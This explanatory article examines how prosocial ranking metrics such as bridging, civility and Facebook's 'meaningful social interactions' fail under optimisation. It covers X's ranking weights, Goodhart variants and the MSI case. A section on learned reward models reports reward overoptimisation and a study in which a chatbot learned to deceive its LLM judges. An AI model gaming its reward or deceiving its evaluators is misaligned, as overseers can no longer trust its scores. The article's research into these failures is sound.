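# Goodhart failures of bridging and civility metrics in recommender systems

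## What do prosocial ranking metrics measure, and what are they meant to stand for?

Social media platforms use recommender systems to choose which posts each user sees. Within such a system, an algorithm called the ranker selects and orders the posts. Most rankers favour posts that a user will probably click, like, share or answer. Some platforms and researchers have tried rankers that favour posts with a high score on a prosocial metric, a number that stands for better relations between people. For instance, a bridging metric may rise when people from opposing political camps approve of the same post, and a civility metric rises when a post is worded politely. These platforms and researchers hope that people who see such posts will come to understand and trust their opponents more.

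Platforms cannot directly measure understanding or trust, so they use proxy metrics, which are measurable quantities that stand in for such goals. A Goodhart failure, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, occurs when optimisation raises a proxy metric while the goal stops improving or gets worse.

### How a ranker orders a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, so its "For You" feed is a convenient example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the code released in 2025 builds the feed. When a user opens it, the system gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from accounts found by models of the user's interests. Machine-learning models then predict how the user will react to each candidate. Filters drop posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that carry a safety flag, and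 a last step mixes the ranked posts with advertisements. The audit found 13 points at which live code depends on models, lists or settings that X left out of the release, so outsiders can see only part of this process.

The order of the posts depends mainly on the value model, the formula by which a ranker combines predicted signals into one score per post. On X it is a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

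Each p is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in a certain way, and each w is the weight the platform gives that reaction. In 2023, according to Li and Gao (2026) in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5. Suppose a holiday photo has a 40% predicted chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while a political jab has a 10% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. With the same predictions, the jab scores higher under the 2023 weights (0.455 to 0.335), but the photo scores higher under the 2026 weights (0.25 to 0.20). Real feeds are less sensitive to the weights than this invented example. When Li and Gao applied the new weights to their reconstruction of the 2023 ranker, the order of posts hardly changed (rank correlation 0.995).

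Weights can also be negative. Social Media Today gave the August 2026 weight for a report as −234, so a one-in-a-thousand predicted chance that the user will report a post cancels a 47% chance of a like. X keeps changing the formula. In October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, it added models that predict how long people will look at a post and find posts that they read to the end.

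Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that more data can improve, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Data on clicks can't settle that judgement. A prosocial ranker changes it, for example by adding a term for predicted approval from both political sides.

Platforms choose between rankers by A/B test, in which they give a new version to a random group of users and compare them with another group left on the old one. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective. It can be a headline goal for the company, such as daily active users. It can be a team's target over six to twelve months, which the platform checks against a group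 of users who never received the team's changes. It can decide whether a feature launches, usually after a test of one or two weeks. Or it can be a term in the value model. A bridging metric influences the feed at any of these levels. Even if it isn't in the value model, engineers optimise it when they keep the versions that raise it and discard the others.

### Why platforms rank by engagement, and why critics object

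Engagement became the usual signal because every session yields clicks, likes and viewing times without anyone having to answer a question, and because ranking by it keeps people on the platform. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The normal feeds in such tests also contain quality filters and many other terms, so predicted engagement cannot explain the whole difference.

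The objection to this signal is that it rewards sensational and divisive posts. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, Ovadya (2022) argued that such posts attract attention, the ranker gives them more of it, and creators (anyone who makes posts and can adapt them to what the ranker rewards) learn to produce more of them. Because attention converts into money and power, Ovadya argued, the ranker also sets incentives for politicians and journalists. Ovadya called this a simplified account resting on limited data, but parts of it have support. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found that Facebook and Twitter users shared posts about the political out-group about twice as often as posts about the in-group.

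Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the algorithmic feed with posts from accounts those users followed, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed because people engage more with what they disagree with.

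Li and Gao class a reply as a slow, thoughtful response. In their data, replies do make up a larger share of the replies, reposts and quotes drawn by credible sources (46%) than of those drawn by low-credibility sources (33%). But people also reply because a post has made them angry, and a reply count doesn't distinguish these replies from thoughtful ones.

### The bridging goal

*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes bridging as a goal that rankers could pursue instead. It defines bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, which makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A recommender system is bridging to the extent that its choices cause such an increase, so a ranker that uses many bridging signals but increases neither understanding nor trust is not bridging.

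Bridging does not require agreement. Ovadya and Thorburn count it as bridging when a voter learns that the other side's values are closer to her own than she had thought, even if she changes none of her opinions. They do not aim to move people towards the political centre or end conflict, and they do not count merely showing people posts from the other side as bridging. They concede that the goal has problems. For example, left and right may share a prejudice against a minority, and that prejudice is in a sense a bridge between them. They also leave open how far digital media have caused the hostility that bridging should reduce.

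### From the goal to a prediction

A ranker cannot use this definition directly. Designers replace the goal with a metric for a whole population, the metric with a signal for a single post, and the signal with a prediction, losing information at each step.

A common metric is affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own political side and towards the other side. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly someone feels towards a group, from 0 to 100. Someone who gives her own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. The gap measures warmth but not understanding. It also doesn't show which feeling changed. If she cools towards her own party, from 80 to 60, the gap narrows to 40 although she likes her opponents no better. Different measures of hostility can even move in opposite directions. Ovadya and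 Thorburn mention an intervention that reduced animosity between partisans but raised support for partisan violence.

A feeling thermometer measures how warmly a person feels toward a group, but a recommender system has to score posts. Designers therefore look for a property of posts, or of the reactions to them, that they believe goes with warmer feelings. The resulting score mostly leaves out cause and effect. Good posts may win approval from both sides without that approval making anyone more trusting, and a post that does good when one person sees it may not do so when ten million people see it.

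The ranker has to score a post before the user has reacted to it, so a model predicts the signal. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions of users' answers to survey questions about posts typically correlated at around 0.2 with the real answers. At that correlation, the predictions account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in the answers.

One ranker in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on feeds from X, Facebook and Reddit, replaced political and social posts with others that a large language model judged "valuable, interesting, and engaging" for both average Republicans and average Democrats. The ranker used the model's guess about these hypothetical readers in place of approval from actual Republicans and Democrats, and that approval was already a proxy for understanding and trust.

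Designers accept these losses because ordinary tests can barely detect changes in the goal itself. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A two-week launch test has little chance of detecting such an effect.

### The families of signal

The best-known signal based on patterns of interaction is diverse approval, which means positive ratings of the same item from people who usually disagree. Approval from an unexpected source suggests accuracy or good faith, and it may prompt a reader to reconsider. Community Notes, the X feature through which users attach corrections and context to posts, displays a note only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. Diverse approval is narrower than cross-partisan engagement, which includes clicks, replies, shares and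 reactions from members of opposing groups, whether friendly or hostile. A 2020 internal Facebook study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality, with less bullying and more respectful language. That supports diverse approval as a sign of quality, which is quite different from trust.

Response bimodality measures whether an item's ratings form two peaks. If an item draws many very low scores, many very high ones and few in between, it probably divides people. A single peak is a better sign. The measure is convenient because it doesn't require knowing which camp each rater belongs to, but this is also a weakness, since a partisan rant seen only by its own side will also produce a single peak.

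Exposure diversity measures how much of what people see comes from sources or political leanings they do not normally encounter. It does not require anyone to react to what they see.

Survey answers are another source. A platform asks a small sample of users whether a post was, say, worth their time, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Surveys can pick up what clicks miss, but the wording matters a good deal. Participants in the workshop had often found that asking whether a post makes the respondent angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Platforms may also choose a question for convenience. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation, which were themselves proxies.

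The remaining family of metrics measures properties of the text, using a classifier or language model to score it for contempt, dehumanising language or civility. The score is available as soon as a post appears, an advantage over approval or surveys. However, it depends more on language and culture than patterns of interaction do, and it does not measure how readers took the post.

### A metric with poor validity from the start

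Exposure diversity is the clearest case of a metric that fails even without optimization pressure. Ovadya and Thorburn imagine a well-meaning platform that shows its users more posts from political leanings they disagree with, sees feed diversity rise, and concludes that understanding is rising too. They judge the metric to have poor validity, meaning that evidence and theory give little support for interpreting it this way.

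Studies of exposure to opposing political views have found different effects. In 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow a bot that reposted messages from the other political side for a month. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. (The study measured political positions, not trust.) In a Facebook experiment published in 2021, Ro'ee Levy offered people subscriptions to news outlets from the other side and found that this made them slightly less hostile to that side. Nyhan and colleagues reduced the share of like-minded posts in Facebook feeds during the 2020 US election and found no measurable change in attitudes. If exposure can help, harm or have no effect, depending on who sees what, then the amount of exposure cannot stand for understanding, even if the platform counts it accurately.

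### Goodhart's law and three faults

Goodhart formulated his law in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, while he worked at the Bank of England. Past data had shown a fairly stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and policymakers hoped to use it to steer the economy. The relation broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart generalised that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, supplied the wording most people now quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

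Both versions of Goodhart's law apply to a measure that was once good. People who use the law loosely apply it to any metric that disappoints, which lumps together three faults that need different remedies.

*Poor initial validity* means that the metric never measured the goal well, as with exposure diversity. Researchers can detect this before launch by comparing the metric with people's attitudes in feeds that do not use it, and the remedy is a better metric.

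*Decay under optimisation* means that the metric tracked the goal reasonably well in ordinary feeds but tracks it less well once a ranker selects for it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the ranker fills feeds with the posts that score highest, which may be unusual ones, and creators notice what does well. Ovadya notes that creators had an incentive to make longer videos after YouTube moved its core measure from video views to watch time in 2012. A check before launch cannot rule out this decay, because its data were collected before the metric became a target.

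*Deliberate manipulation* is raising the score on purpose without supplying what it stands for. For example, someone might run accounts that pose as members of both parties and approve the same post. A metric may be highly valid among honest users and still be easy to fake, so part of the remedy is security work against false accounts and coordinated rating.

The line between decay and manipulation is not always clear. A publisher might drift towards inoffensive stories because they reach more people, which is adaptation, or commission them purely to raise its score, which is close to gaming. If the metric rises while trust stays flat, that alone is not enough to tell which problem is responsible.

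In their proposal, Ovadya and Thorburn listed as open questions how the different versions of Goodhart's law might affect bridging metrics and which signals would best resist strategic manipulation. They suspected that diverse approval might reward shallow posts such as cat memes. They also asked what "bridging-bait", content made to score well on a bridging metric without doing any bridging, would look like.

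## Why does a metric stop tracking its goal once a ranker optimises it?

A metric can stop tracking its goal in several ways, some much more harmful than others. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Its basic model suits a feed well. Each post has a true value G for the goal, which nobody can observe, and a score M on the metric. The ranker shows only posts with M above some threshold, and optimising harder means raising that threshold.

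### Selecting for noise

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a ranker that selects for an imperfect metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. In the simplest model, the metric M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A very high M usually comes from a fairly high G and some positive noise, so the chosen posts do less for the goal than their scores suggest. For example, a platform may estimate cross-party approval from the few people who have rated a post so far. Some posts at the top of its list appeal to both sides, while others happened to reach unusually generous raters.

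Suppose the metric and the goal are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at 0.6. A post's expected value on the goal is then 0.6 times its metric score. The top 10% of posts by metric score average 1.75 on the metric and 1.05 on the goal, while the top 1% average 2.67 and 1.60. The gap grows from 0.70 to 1.07. Under this variant alone, stricter selection always raises the expected value on the goal, but anyone who reads the metric as if it were the goal overstates the gain by two-thirds.

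The correlation between the metric and the goal also weakens among the chosen posts, from 0.6 in the whole pool to 0.29 within the top 10% and 0.23 within the top 1%, because posts with similar scores differ mainly in noise. By Strathern's wording the metric has ceased to be a good measure, but optimising it still improves the goal, so a falling correlation does not prove harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this outcome benign. It proves that normal distributions lead to this outcome even if the error is correlated with the goal, provided the goal varies more than the error.

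*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to counter, since Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. Discounting leaves the order of posts unchanged if all scores are equally noisy, but if some are noisier than others, a platform can rank a post with five high ratings below one with five hundred.

### Errors with heavy tails

The reassuring result depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Shares per post are an example, since most posts get almost none and a few get millions. When a score includes a heavy-tailed error, extremely high scores are usually the result of very large errors.

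*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of stricter selection depends on the tail of the error. When the error is independent of the goal and heavy-tailed, and the goal has a finite average and a much lighter tail, the average goal among the selected items approaches the average of the whole pool as the threshold rises without limit. In a feed, the strictest selection would then improve understanding no more than showing posts at random. If the independent error has a light enough tail instead, and the goal has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average goal among the selected items without limit.

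El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, traced how a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 changes as selection on the metric gets stricter. With exponentially distributed errors, the goal rises to a plateau, after which further selection neither helps nor hurts. With errors that follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, the goal rises and then drops sharply to where it started. They derive a rough limit for the power-law case. If metric and goal correlate at ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, a platform could safely select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% would require 0.99995. The survey predictions that Cunningham and colleagues describe reach a correlation of only about 0.2.

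A few odd items are enough to make an optimised metric stop tracking its goal. In a toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a text generator produces each of two reasonable outputs 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Across its normal output, better texts tend to score higher, but the bad one scores highest. To add something similar to the example above, suppose one post in a thousand scores 10 on the metric for reasons unrelated to the goal, and the rest behave as before.

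| Share of posts shown | Metric, normal errors | Goal, normal errors | Metric, with the odd posts | Goal, with the odd posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.05 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 3.43 | 1.46 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The odd posts lower the correlation across the whole pool only from 0.60 to 0.57, so researchers who check the metric before launch would hardly notice them. They would not harm the results of a mildly selective ranker either, but a very selective ranker would show only these posts.

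The assumption that a metric's error is independent of the goal is doubtful for feeds. A joke about a minority that left and right both dislike may win approval from both sides, and the error is then large because the post is bad. When error depends on the goal in this way, optimising the metric can push the goal below its starting point. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur with low values of the goal, and optimisation drives the goal to its minimum. Without independence, even light-tailed error does not guarantee that optimisation improves the goal. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, only items of middling quality have noisy scores and the noise is normal, yet strict selection still returns the goal to its average.

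Heavy tails are plausible for raw counts of likes or shares. Predicted probabilities and classifier scores lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense, although a rare group of bad posts may still get the highest scores. The theorems also describe a threshold that rises without limit, but a user on X who reads 17 posts from a pool of about 1,700 candidates sees the top 1%. Whether that is strict enough to do harm depends on the errors of the particular metric. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

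### Posts unlike the ones that validated the metric

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting on a metric leads into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. A simplified model may fit ordinary cases well enough but fail at the extremes, or the relation itself may change beyond some point. In one of their examples, instruments underreport wind speed in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the usual relation between measured speed and damage breaks down.

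In a feed, the change could come when the ranker runs out of political posts that both sides approve of. Suppose these posts do tend to explain an opponent's reasons well. A ranker that selects for ever higher approval will use them up and move on to sunsets and rescued dogs, which nearly everyone likes but which teach nobody anything about their opponents. The researchers who validated the metric on political posts were right about those posts, but they extrapolated to other kinds. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes abruptly.

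The pool of posts can also change even if the threshold doesn't rise. If a platform validates a metric on posts from accounts people follow and then starts recommending posts from strangers, the ranker is using the metric on posts for which nobody has checked it.

### Correlation without causation

So far the ranker has only picked from a set of posts. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise the metric and the intervention changes how the metric relates to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish interventions on a common cause of the metric and the goal, on a variable in the causal chain between them, and on the metric alone. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in exam technique acts on a common cause of their marks in two different tests. Marks in one test may then predict marks in the other less well.

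Suppose a platform finds that users who often like posts from the other party also trust that party more. It starts showing everyone the other party's posts about sport, and cross-party likes go up. But in the original data, trust produced the likes. The new likes come from an interest in sport, so there is no reason to expect more trust.

The problem in this example can arise without measurement error, unusual posts or cheating. To detect it, the platform would need an experiment that changes what people see and then measures trust, because a larger sample of the same data would only confirm the correlation. The fault is close to poor initial validity, since raising likes in this way would never have increased trust. To an engineer, though, it looks like decay under optimisation, because the correlation weakens after launch.

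### Creators who respond

In adversarial Goodhart, agents pursuing their own goals cause the metric to stop tracking its goal. Some anticipate the metric and use it for their own ends. Others change their behaviour because the platform has given them an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case a cobra effect, after the (possibly apocryphal) story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

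A ranker that promotes posts approved by both parties creates a similar incentive. A campaign might post tributes to local firefighters under its candidate's logo. Democrats and Republicans sincerely approve, so the candidate gains an audience, but neither side learns anything about the other. The adversarial category includes creators who adapt in good faith as well as deliberate manipulators.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su et al., 2026) simulated such adaptation with documents competing for a place in the answers of an AI search engine. In each of 20 rounds, a language model ranked the documents. A statistical model then found the five features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top tenth, and a second language model rewrote about 29% of the losing documents to resemble the winners. Another model judged the documents' quality. At the start, documents that resembled the winners tended to be better.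 By the end, this correlation had fallen in all six subject areas, by 0.07 on average. It changed much less when documents in three of the areas were rewritten towards random targets instead.

The simulated creators did not plan ahead or respond to each other's plans, and they received a clearer signal of what wins than real creators do. Even so, the correlation stayed positive, and the average quality of the documents hardly changed in several areas and rose in one. The experiment shows that a metric can become less informative as creators adapt to it, which is a milder result than a decline in the goal itself. Creators on a real platform also have limited time, so they may spend less of it on work that the metric does not reward.

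### What optimisation pressure means for a ranker

Theoretical work usually represents optimisation pressure as a single number, such as the height of the threshold. A platform can increase this pressure in at least four ways, only one of which is visible in the value model.

One visible influence on how hard a ranker optimises a signal is the signal's weight. For example, a value model might add a bridging score to an engagement score, where the two are independent, normally distributed and on the same scale. If bridging has a quarter of the weight of engagement, the top-ranked 1% of posts average 0.65 standard deviations above the mean on bridging. With equal weights they average 1.88, and with four times the weight they average 2.59, close to the 2.67 from ranking on bridging alone.

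The size of the candidate pool matters too, since a larger pool contains more extreme posts. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that drawing more candidates can expose rarer errors in the scorer. If one post in 10,000 has a badly inflated score, a pool of 170 posts has about a 2% chance of containing such a post, a pool of 1,700 about 16% and a pool of 17,000 about 82%. Enlarging the pool therefore puts more optimisation pressure on the metric, even if the platform doesn't change any weights.

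Retraining adds optimisation pressure over time. Each new version of a ranker learns from reactions to posts that earlier versions chose. If those versions rarely showed long explanations of the other side's views, the next version has few reactions to learn from and may keep underrating them. Users' tastes may also shift towards what they have been seeing. By contrast, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on fresh human judgements slows the harm from optimisation, though each further round helps less.

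Launch decisions are the least obvious source of this problem. A team that tries 100 versions of a ranker and keeps the one with the best bridging score is selecting among rankers much as a ranker selects among posts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a choice of this kind. Their recommender offers items along a single scale, asks the user whether the next one should be higher or lower, and adjusts. The user's wishes drift towards what the recommender has already shown. The designers choose the size of the adjustment by predicted satisfaction, but they underestimate the drift. Over 100,000 possible settings, their prediction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the setting with the best prediction (61,099) achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best available setting would have achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this as strong evidence about real platforms,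 but it shows how a fairly high correlation across all candidates can mislead people who pick the single best one.

Averages in A/B tests can also hide groups of users for whom a proxy metric gives the wrong signal. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for judging how reliable proxy metrics are in online experiments, looks for these groups. For example, a bridging score could match changes in trust among moderates but not among strong partisans, and a team that bases launches on the overall score would misjudge the effect on partisans each time.

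### Overoptimisation in learned reward models

The most detailed measurements of what happens as optimisation pressure rises come from language models. Developers often train a reward model on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a chatbot for the predicted preference. In a recommender system, a model that predicts whether users will call a post worth their time plays the same role when a ranker uses it to choose posts.

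Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, so that they could measure the goal cheaply. Smaller proxy models learned from its verdicts on pairs of answers. The researchers then optimised against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The second method, called best-of-n, closely resembles a ranker choosing from a pool. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gain in gold score fitted the formula

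R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). The constant α gives the initial rate of gain and β the damage that builds up. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at α/β. The researchers chose the formula from data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. That sixtyfold increase raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2, because distance grows very slowly with the number of candidates.

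Gao and colleagues attributed the initial shortfall to regressional Goodhart and the later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues examined two other reward models and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. Their theorem rules out a decline if the tails are light and the errors are independent of true quality, so they suspect that the errors are related to quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model stands in for people, so the results leave out any difference between its scores and what people want.

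Later studies have found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports one for methods that train a chatbot on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a proxy can be optimised before the goal suffers. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Taken at face value, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, increases that gain by only about 40%. If prosocial metrics behave the same way, a platform that surveys many more users can optimise only somewhat harder.

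Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a chatbot using language models to judge its answers. With simple judges, the training judge's score rose while a stronger gold judge's score fell, as is familiar. With judges that reason before they score, the gold judge's score rose too, but the researchers read the answers and found that the chatbot had learned to deceive judges, including one that had no part in the training. The same could happen if one language model scored posts for bridging and another checked the results, since both might miss the same flaws.

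### A test for a Goodhart failure

A ranker has a Goodhart failure if stronger optimisation keeps raising the metric while an independent measure of the goal flattens or falls. Wahi uses a rising metric and a falling independent measure as the working sign of overoptimisation, but also counts cases in which quality stays the same. In one such case, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23% to 80%, largely because the explanations adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at finding defects.

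*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a Goodhart failure in the strict sense, in a language model trained for legal reasoning. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

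To apply the test to a feed, researchers need several levels of optimisation pressure, such as four weights on the bridging score, and a measure of trust or understanding that was not used to build the ranker. A widening gap between metric and goal is not enough, because regressional Goodhart produces one while the goal is still improving. An imperfect metric isn't enough either, since a score that equals the goal plus a constant is wrong for every post but still ranks them all correctly.

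A single null result does not meet the test. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* preregistered ten outcomes and found significant effects on three, which did not include empathy between the political groups. The rankers may have optimised a metric until it stopped tracking empathy, but it is equally possible that the metric never had much to do with empathy, that the feeds changed too little, or that the effect was too small to detect. In a simple comparison of two groups, researchers need about 6,300 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, the upper end of what ranking changes typically achieve. The experiment analysed 9,386 people, divided among five rankers and a control group. Detecting a difference between the effects of two similar weights on a bridging score would require many more people.

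## What happened when Facebook ranked posts by “meaningful social interactions”?

In January 2018 Facebook began to rank its News Feed by a metric it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, which it had chosen as a proxy for better relations between people. Creators had years to adapt to the metric. Frances Haugen, a former employee, later leaked more than 1,300 internal documents, several of which describe in unusual detail what happened as Facebook optimised for MSI.

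MSI counted comments, reactions and shares, with different multipliers for friends, strangers and members of the same group. It was not a bridging score, because it ignored whether the people involved disagreed about politics or treated each other with respect. An argument between two cousins could earn as many points as an exchange of condolences. The case is therefore evidence about how a company and the creators on its platform respond to a prosocial metric, but not about whether a metric based on diverse approval would fail in the same way.

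### The aim and the points

Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to interact with their friends about and show these posts higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles did less for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Axios reported that Facebook would also stop measuring success by time spent and look at engagement such as comments instead.

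Facebook also had a business reason. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article that draws on the leaked documents, that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017. Posts in which people wrote about their own lives had been declining for years. Staff feared users might eventually leave. They never established the cause of these declines, but suspected that professional video was part of it. A metric made of comments and reactions suited both aims, so Facebook could count a rise in MSI as a success even if users got on no better.

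CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* lists the point values from an internal Facebook document. A like earned 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare earned 5. A comment, a message in a group or a reply to an event invitation earned 15. Comments, messages and reshares with a photo, video or link earned 30. Of these values, Hagey and Horwitz mention only the 30 points for "significant" comments. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, confirm that even a one-character comment once counted as much as 15 likes.

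Suppose a photo of a new baby gets 200 likes, and a post attacking a politician gets 20 angry reactions and 30 plain comments. Without the multipliers, the photo scores 200 points and the attack scores 20 × 5 + 30 × 15 = 550 points, even though at most 50 people responded to it.

The ranker used predictions of these reactions. One component, called downstream MSI, moved a post up if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. According to a CNN story carried by the television station KEYT, Facebook tested the metric at various strengths on some of its users three times before launch. Such tests could show how users responded, but creators had little reason to change their posts when the ranker applied to few of their readers.

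### The weight on anger

The five points for an angry reaction later became the best-known detail of the case. Facebook had given all emoji reactions this weight in 2017, because choosing an emoji took slightly more effort than a like and seemed to signal a stronger response. One employee asked whether it would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts, in a message that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced. Merrill and Oremus trace the later changes. (CBS News leaves out the cut to 4.)

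| Date | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" | Points for the attack post above, with comments at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 550 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 530 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 480 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | 450 |

Even when angry reactions have zero weight, the attack scores more than twice as high as the photo, because most of the attack's points come from comments.

Reason (2021) objected to the headlines about anger on other grounds. "Love" had the same weight as "angry" for most of this period, and users clicked it 11 billion times a week, against 429 million for "angry", so "love" added far more to posts' scores across Facebook as a whole. But those totals cover all kinds of posts, and Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. The weight on anger could still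 matter a good deal when ranking political posts against each other.

After Facebook set the weight on the anger reaction to zero, company data scientists found that users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity stayed the same. That change may not account for the whole improvement, because Facebook adjusted other signals at about the same time. For example, it raised the value of "love" and "sad" from 1.5 likes to 2, and stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed. Facebook could stop this deliberate manipulation without deciding what a meaningful interaction was.

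Merrill and Oremus also report that in 2019 a data scientist discovered that Facebook's scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but the data scientist found that a few reached as much as a billion, so the scores in effect had a heavy tail. Facebook demoted posts it judged harmful by halving their scores, which made no practical difference to a post with a billion points.

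### What staff, publishers and parties reported

MSI achieved some of what Facebook wanted. In internal tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

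The data scientists found the problem mainly in public content, such as politics and news. Comments under a friend's holiday photo are usually friendly, but those under a political post may well be insults. The metric may therefore have had poor initial validity for politics, even if it measured good relations among friends tolerably well. According to a December 2019 report quoted by CBS News, people who commented to complain about a post did not realise that the algorithm would show them more like it.

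In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best under the new ranking. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about self-care and animals had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so it had an interest in the matter, but Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously enough to cite it in a memo.

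Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid making them, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and some European parties said they had even changed policy positions to do better on the platform. But according to Polskie Radio, which cites NBC News, an employee reported that extremist parties in several countries celebrated the reward for their "provocation strategies".

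These accounts are good evidence that some creators adapted to the ranking change, though they cannot show how many did. They came from different countries and from people who would have liked the incentive to go away, and the Polish party named the ranking change as its reason. But they are creators' own accounts, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for tactics they would have chosen anyway.

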